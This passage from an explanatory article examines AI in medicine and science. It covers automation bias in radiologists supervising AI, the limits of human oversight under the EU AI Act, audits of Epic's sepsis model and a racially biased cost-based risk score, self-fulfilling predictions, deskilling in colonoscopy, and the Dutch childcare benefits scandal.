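The results for clinical articles, which report research on patients, are less consistent. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited by a clinical article, but researchers and laboratories that used AlphaFold2 showed no clear increase in these citations. The effect on papers came entirely from those that cited AlphaFold2 indirectly. In a typical case, a clinical article might cite a study of a disease, which in turn cites a paper that used AlphaFold2. AlphaFold2 may have contributed something essential or almost nothing to that chain of research.

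### Between a structure and a medicine

A medicine usually works by binding to a protein, so chemists test many molecules against a protein early in the search for a drug. Hill and Stein checked whether these tests had shifted towards the proteins that gained most from AlphaFold2, and found no sign of it. They estimated a relative increase of 2%, but a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from their figures runs from a 22% fall to a 34% rise, so a shift as large as the one in basic research remains possible. The data come mostly from published papers, and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished.

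If the shift really is absent, Hill and Stein think the reason may be that a structure isn't enough to start a drug project. Chemists also need evidence that the protein contributes to a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. Papers linking the newly predicted proteins to disease did increase, particularly in 2024, so drug research may follow. Hill and Stein think it's less likely that the useful drug targets already had measured structures, because a US research programme estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

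The history of saquinavir, an HIV drug, shows how much is needed to turn a protein structure into a drug. When structural biologists first reported the structure of an HIV enzyme in 1989, researchers already knew that the virus needs this enzyme to multiply. Chemists used the structure to design molecules that would block the enzyme, and US regulators approved saquinavir in 1995. That was unusually fast, because regulators had sped up their reviews during the AIDS epidemic. Hill and Stein estimate that developing a drug normally takes 10 to 15 years.

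Faster prediction shortens only one part of drug development. If a drug takes 12 years to develop and measuring the protein's structure takes one of them, an instant and perfect prediction would still leave 11 years of work. Prediction could save more time if it also helped chemists choose better molecules, but those molecules would still need safety tests and trials in patients.

None of the three studies measures effects on health. To do that, researchers would have to follow drugs aimed at proteins with newly predicted structures through trials and into use, and estimate which of them would have existed without AlphaFold2. Few such drugs could have reached patients by now.

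The overall effect on welfare is even harder to measure. It includes the money biologists save when a prediction replaces an experiment, an amount that Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say nobody has estimated. It also includes the time biologists lose to wrong predictions, and the value of the research they would otherwise have done. Even a complete count of papers, structures and patents would not measure their value.

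## Experiments on people who supervise models

In most of the uses described so far, a person makes the final decision. A radiologist can ignore the AI's mark on a scan, and a biologist can discard a predicted structure. This lets people correct a model's mistakes, but it also lets them overrule the model when it is right. Someone less accurate than the model may have trouble telling which they are doing.

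### The combined error rate

Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases. Its supervisor accepts 80% of the errors and wrongly overrides 4% of the correct outputs. Out of 10,000 cases:

| | Model right (9,500) | Model wrong (500) |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor accepts** | 9,120 right | 400 wrong |
| **Supervisor overrides** | 380 wrong | 100 right |

The final decision is wrong in 780 cases, or 7.8%, so the model would have done better alone. The supervisor doesn't look careless, because she overrules the model 480 times, almost exactly as often as it is wrong. But in most of the cases she overrules, the model was right.

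In general, let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. Then

combined error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

and oversight reduces the error rate only if

ec > (1 − e)w

Supervision improves accuracy only if the errors caught outnumber the correct outputs spoiled. Here the supervisor catches errors in 1% of all cases and spoils correct outputs in 3.8%. To break even while catching the same errors, she could override only one correct output in 95.

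The condition gets harder to meet as models improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that the supervisor could wrongly change. This supervisor, with the same habits, would improve the results of any model that was wrong more than a sixth of the time.

The formula counts all mistakes equally. If the errors she catches are on average more than 3.8 times as harmful as the ones she introduces, her supervision reduces total harm even though it raises the error rate. A hospital might accept more errors overall if she reliably caught the model's most dangerous ones.

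### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each image, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

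| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall (rough calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the first two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%, so the two less experienced groups did worse than the "system" they were checking, and the most experienced group did about as well.

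These figures shouldn't be applied to real clinics. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists never read the images without suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised their scores on the other images, so the drop from about 80% to 20% may overstate how much a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy compared with no suggestion. The experiment is still good evidence that experience reduces automation bias without removing it.

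A more recent study used a commercial AI tool and did include unaided readings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then with it six weeks later. In the 14 cancer cases the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images.

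False alarms had the opposite effect. For 14 mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can inspect a marked spot and dismiss it, but when the tool misses a cancer, they have no prompt to check. The researchers therefore suggest that developers concentrate on reducing missed cancers. This was a small pilot study with an unusually high number of errors, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening is unknown.

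False alarms can mislead people too, especially beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm on the same scans. Very experienced readers rated them as normal in 19 of 30 readings both times.

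People also defer in this way to human experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

### When the model is better than most experts

Planted errors show that people can be misled, but not whether a good model helps on balance. To test that, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various chest conditions from the X-rays of 324 past patients. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw a narrow AI model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The model had learned from about 250,000 X-rays and had no access to the histories.

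The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but there was still room for them to improve on it, because they noticed things that its predictions didn't reflect. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the model scored 0.85, while a statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' scored 0.88.

The radiologists didn't achieve this gain. Seeing the predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the model's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the model was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the model was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently, and usually correctly, ruled a condition out. Clinical histories improved accuracy by about 4%.

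Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence. First, the radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight. That alone would have wasted some of the benefit but done no harm, since moving part of the way towards a better answer still brings a person closer to it. Second, they treated the prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they were examining.

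For example, suppose a doctor puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 4 before looking at the X-ray. She sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, so they are now even. The AI then reports pneumonia because of the same shadow, so its report adds no information. If she treats the report as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 4 to 1, a probability of 80% when it should be 50%.

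The same person can trust an AI too much and too little, like the invented supervisor who accepts most errors and still overrides hundreds of correct outputs. The finding that radiologists gave the AI too little weight therefore doesn't contradict Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists seemed to trust it too much. Telling people to trust AI more would lead them to override fewer correct outputs but accept more errors, and telling them to trust it less would do the reverse. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, they need to get better at recognising which outputs are wrong.

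Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence correctly, hospitals should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and give few to a radiologist assisted by the AI. (MASAI used the AI partly in this way, to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.) One weakness of the study is that most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists, who may have made the same mistakes. The results were similar when the researchers built this standard in several other ways.

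### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
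| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Whether AI helps therefore depends on whether the baseline is the person alone or the model alone. A hospital that relies on doctors alone would usually gain by giving them a good model. But where the model was more accurate than the person, adding the person usually made the results worse. In over 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

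Two tasks from one study, both with the same design, illustrate the pattern. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI again 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this directly.

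In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. AI agents searched for studies and extracted data from 420 papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The 0.35 figure is also based on just 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The 2024 analysis is more relevant to narrow models, but the same pattern recurred with newer systems in an almost entirely different set of studies.

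These averages cover very different tasks, and results vary a lot between trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. However, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports another randomised trial, in which students working with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either the model alone or students without it.

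Most of these experiments also took place in laboratories or used invented or past cases. People may become better at supervising a particular model after months of seeing where it goes wrong, or they may become less attentive. Short experiments can't show which happens.

### Historians and grandmasters

Ithaca, a narrow model from DeepMind, restores damaged Greek inscriptions. Its developers trained it on tens of thousands of texts and tested it by hiding up to ten characters of undamaged text. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) reports that historians working alone restored the hidden characters correctly 25% of the time, Ithaca alone 62%, and historians who could see Ithaca's suggestions 72%.

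The historians did better with Ithaca than Ithaca did alone, even though the model was much better at the task than they were. The pooled results suggest this is unusual. It probably helped that Ithaca gave them 20 possible restorations, ranked by probability, which they could compare with what they knew about the period and the type of document. In Ithaca's overall test, this list contained the correct restoration 78% of the time. Choosing a plausible phrase from a list is much easier than producing one, and a supervisor who rejects the first suggestion has 19 others to consider.

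The "historians" were two graduate students with seven years of training, so the result is weak evidence of how historians in general would do. Assael and colleagues do not claim that the pair represent their profession. They intended the test to measure how difficult the task was and the potential for cooperation.

People might also become better supervisors by learning what a superhuman model knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. They then chose positions to illustrate each pattern.

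Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best move in a set of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's answers, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

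In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance exposed the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero profitably sacrifice its queen several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing it.

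The experiment failed to teach other ideas, such as giving up material in return for more space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early position but rejected AlphaZero's choice in a later one. Schut and colleagues think people may need more examples to learn this idea.

All four players improved, but the fourth did so by only one position. There was no comparison group, so the later positions may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the exercise. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the experiment shows people learning to agree with a model but doesn't test whether they can recognise its mistakes. Even so, it gives some reason to think that people can understand some superhuman knowledge, at least if they are among the best players in the world and have a lot of help.

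### Explanations, confidence scores and first judgements

In an interview with the RSNA, a radiologists' society, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues included versions of all three. The radiologists saw probabilities, received training that included 50 worked examples, and in some cases could earn a bonus for accuracy. They still gained nothing on average from the AI, and the bonus made no significant difference.

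The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explanations or confidence scores. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its output. But they were compared with people working alone, so they could have gained by following a good model more often, without getting better at catching its errors. The researchers also warn that the studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

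An explanation can be convincing without being accurate. Programs that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction usually only approximate them, after the prediction has been made. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

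A clearer display can have a similar effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen where people review an AI agent's work, so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent and often felt highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Some ran checks too general to reveal the defects, and others found evidence of them but misread it.

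Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding who handles a case than for helping someone judge it. A model can settle the cases where it is confident and pass the rest to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that such a system had passed to people. The model had answered 46 of them correctly. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the change was 5 points and could have been due to chance, and people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. It might be better to hide the model's answer in the cases it passes to people.

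A supervisor can also record her own judgement before seeing the model's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with limits on workload, written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and audits of a sample of agreements. The model can't have influenced this first judgement, and recording it makes it possible to count how often she later changes a right answer to a wrong one.

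Judging a case before seeing the AI's prediction doesn't guarantee a better final decision. In one version of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists judged every case without AI, then judged it again with the prediction. When Agarwal and colleagues pooled these results with those from a version in which the order varied, the predictions still made decisions worse where the radiologist had confidently ruled a condition out.

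*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) examined why trainee radiologists revise their first judgements. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Changing a rating involves another look at the image, but a change in confidence alone may only be reassurance.

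Making a full first judgement on every case also uses up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. For a task beyond human capacity, people can't make one at all. Nobody can work out a protein's structure by eye before looking at AlphaFold2's prediction, for example. Checking the output by proof or experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't require a first judgement.

### Article 14 and what oversight is for

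The EU's AI Act counts many systems used in medicine, hiring and policing as "high-risk". Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
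- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules assume abilities people lack. If supervisors can't reliably spot a model's errors, requiring them to do so gives false reassurance and may make it easier to adopt a bad system.

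The experiments largely support Green on case-by-case review and give reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received it without the deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether training helps, but it does show that this course didn't fully protect the physicians.

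A defender of Article 14 can reply that catching individual errors is only part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts people who take control from a system and specialists in technical failures among its overseers. Many of these jobs don't require outperforming the model on individual cases. An auditor who compares a random sample of 1,000 outputs with the eventual outcomes can estimate a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, even if she couldn't have produced any of the outputs herself. If the rate later jumps to 20%, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner, she can have the system switched off.

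Someone also has to answer for what the system does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a requirement called tracing, which means that a system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. Someone who signs hundreds of outputs a day without the means to check them hardly meets that requirement. In medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a doctor may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. The managers who chose the system, decided whether to audit it and set the workload often have more influence over the error rate than the doctor.

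This reply is a good defence of keeping people in charge of a system, but it does not answer Green's objection to individual review. It also works only where the outcomes become known, which excludes cases such as loans that a bank refused. Green proposes requiring public bodies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. They can test the condition ec > (1 − e)w by running the model with and without its supervisor on cases with known answers and comparing the errors.

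## Audits of deployed models and reports of harm

Green's test compares a model's output with what happened. Outside researchers can often audit a model already in use by making this comparison from stored records. Audits have found serious faults in narrow models that had no goals of their own and only advised people.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in over half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

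Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. The counts below follow from their figures.

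| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so predictions made after sepsis began but before treatment counted as successes.

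*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports a later analysis of 77,000 patients. The model's AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when the analysis used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when it used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered. This resembles data leakage, and a model can score very well this way without giving doctors any new information.

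Epic objected that the 2021 study had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of its system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. That kind of evidence matters most, although the association could also reflect other improvements in care.

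Despite the model's poor accuracy, its alerts may have done more good than harm. Of the 843 septic patients it flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so about one alert in 38 could have sped up treatment. By the net benefit formula, the alerts are worthwhile if an unnecessary check does less than 1/37 as much harm as a timely treatment does good. That seems possible, since a check may take only minutes and sepsis can kill.

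However, this assumes that staff respond to every alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that distribution shift may have caused this, since the pandemic had changed which patients were in hospital. This was a failure of accuracy rather than a loss of control, since the hospital had no trouble switching the alerts off.

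### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients, and a newer definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

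| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians acted | Alert threshold (0–100) | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The new version improves on the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the same health systems. It also loses little accuracy when the researchers count only scores from before clinicians acted. Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, agree fairly well with the outside test. But most alerts are still false, and a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The model also needs a blood count to make a reliable prediction in the first hour, so the study excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

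Hospitals were already using the new alerts during the study, which may have inflated the results. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection once a clinician orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis and the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the effect was small, because the rate of sepsis didn't change after hospitals began using the new version.

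Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the new version at Mass General Brigham without showing anyone the scores. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, and 0.94 and 0.85 for two other official definitions of sepsis. Two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. A hospital that wants to use the model for these patients should therefore expect it to perform less well than the overall AUC suggests.

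Neither 2026 study measured whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, Epic said more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### A score that predicted the wrong thing

A model can also fail because its developers chose the wrong target, even if it predicts that target accurately. US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to pick them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a widely used risk score that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. According to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, health systems applied this software to 70 million patients a year.

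The US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. A model that uses cost as a stand-in for illness, on the reasoning that sick people need more care, can therefore underestimate how much help Black patients need. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist regularly and has care that costs $10,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and has care that costs $6,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as less in need of help.

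Obermeyer and colleagues found this error by comparing patients with the same score and looking for signs of uncontrolled illness in their records. The Black patients were considerably sicker. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme for 1,000 people, about 288 places would go to different people.

The cost predictions were accurate, so checking them against later bills would not have revealed the problem. A more powerful model would have predicted costs better without solving it. The remedy is to predict a more direct measure of health, which requires someone to notice that cost and need are different.

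### Self-fulfilling predictions

The Epic and cost audits could compare predictions with later records because the models had not completely changed what those records contained. The comparison becomes harder when doctors use a prediction to decide on treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves.

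In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to survive at least six months, and uses a model to identify them. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and doctors stop treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients the treatment was helping.

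The following numbers are invented to fit the example, with 100 patients in each group:

| Survivors at six months | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 20 |

The new policy causes 20 additional deaths. For a model that sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors it had placed in the better group and the share of deceased patients it had placed in the worse group.

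Before the change: AUC = ½ (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60

After the change: AUC = ½ (60/80 + 80/120) ≈ 0.71

The model now looks better because withholding treatment has widened the difference between the groups. A doctor who reviews individual cases will also see that most patients with a poor forecast died, as predicted, but not that some would have lived with treatment.

The reverse can happen too. If doctors give preventive drugs to people with a high predicted risk of heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and the model will look less accurate because it has helped. What a change in AUC means therefore depends on whom doctors treat and what they did before:

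| Doctors now treat patients with | Previously they treated | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A good expected outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| A good expected outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The proof covers a simple case in which the model adds one yes-or-no fact about each patient, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, so the table is more useful as a warning than as a diagnostic tool.

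Another standard check is calibration, which means that about 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival should survive. In the example, this check would show a change, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But a helpful model also loses its calibration when doctors act on it. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that stays calibrated has changed no outcomes. If the developers retrained the model on the new records, it would correctly forecast 20% and the warning sign would disappear.

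Nobody knows how often this happens in practice, but the conditions for it exist. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a trial that randomly assigns the model to clinicians instead of patients.

### Loss of skill

A model can also change the people who use it. In a 2025 study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopy. They examined only colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

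Before the introduction, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after statistical adjustment for other factors.

One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to point out polyps. But the study was observational, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. For instance, if the centres tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have polyps, the remaining patients would have had fewer. The season or some unrelated trend could also have contributed. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last.

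*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* urges caution about the finding but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, treats it as emerging evidence that skills may decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it an early signal and reports that its search found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

If the loss is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without the AI. In the trials that Hassan and colleagues pooled, the AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 8 percentage points. If a clinic had both that gain and the Polish loss of 6 points, it would find adenomas in fewer patients overall than if it had never adopted the AI, unless it used the AI in at least about 43% of its colonoscopies. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different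 doctors and patients. A loss of skill would also weaken oversight, because a doctor who has become worse at spotting polyps is less likely to notice one that the AI misses.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government helps parents pay for childcare. The tax authorities decided which applications to investigate using a model that scored each one for its risk of being inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls it the risk classification model. The model was self-learning, meaning that it adjusted its scoring from experience.

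The Dutch data protection authority tested the model with pairs of invented applicants who were identical except for nationality. According to the University of Antwerp, the non-Dutch applicants received higher risk scores. The university's analysis also found that officials had failed to monitor the model for bias and had indirectly caused some of it. Officials can cause bias through the training data. If they check foreign parents more often, they will record more of those parents' errors, and a model trained on those records will rate foreign parents as riskier.

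Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, mostly from low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities. The scandal brought down the government. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes the accusations to a discriminatory algorithmic system.

But no one could lose money because of a high risk score alone. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry, deals at length with the "all or nothing" approach to repayment. People made this rule, enforced it and defended it against appeals. Under it, a family that had received €10,000 but was entitled to €9,500 could have to repay the full €10,000 instead of the €500 difference.

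A second inquiry, in 2024, concluded that all three branches of the state had become blind to people and the law. According to BTW Media's summary of the inquiry, politicians pressed for tougher enforcement, laws left officials little discretion, officials treated warning signs as grounds for suspicion, and judges upheld the harsh results. Even Amnesty describes the model as a "small, but important" part of the scandal in its FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021).

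The model helped determine which families were investigated, and it seems to account for much of the unfair scrutiny of foreigners. The severity of the harm seems to come mostly from the repayment rules and the officials who enforced them. If the state had chosen families at random under the same rules, it would still have ruined families over small errors, though not the same families. Proportionate repayments would have made an honest mistake cost far less, although the model would still have led to unfair investigations of more foreign parents.

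Human involvement did not protect these families, because the people in charge contributed to the harm. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a Dutch commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### How common such failures are

Researchers tend to audit models that are widely used or already under suspicion, and a dramatic failure is more likely to attract attention than a model that works as expected. Failures are therefore probably more common among well-known audits than among all models. But Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, so many failures may go unnoticed. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from the published cases.

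Even a single model's failure rate is hard to determine, because results can vary widely between tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

A failure in one model doesn't mean that others with the same purpose will fail. Nurses and intensive-care doctors were involved from the start in designing TREWS, a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a study at several hospitals that linked TREWS to fewer deaths from sepsis and faster treatment with antibiotics. The two models differed in their data, their targets and the support hospitals gave them, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

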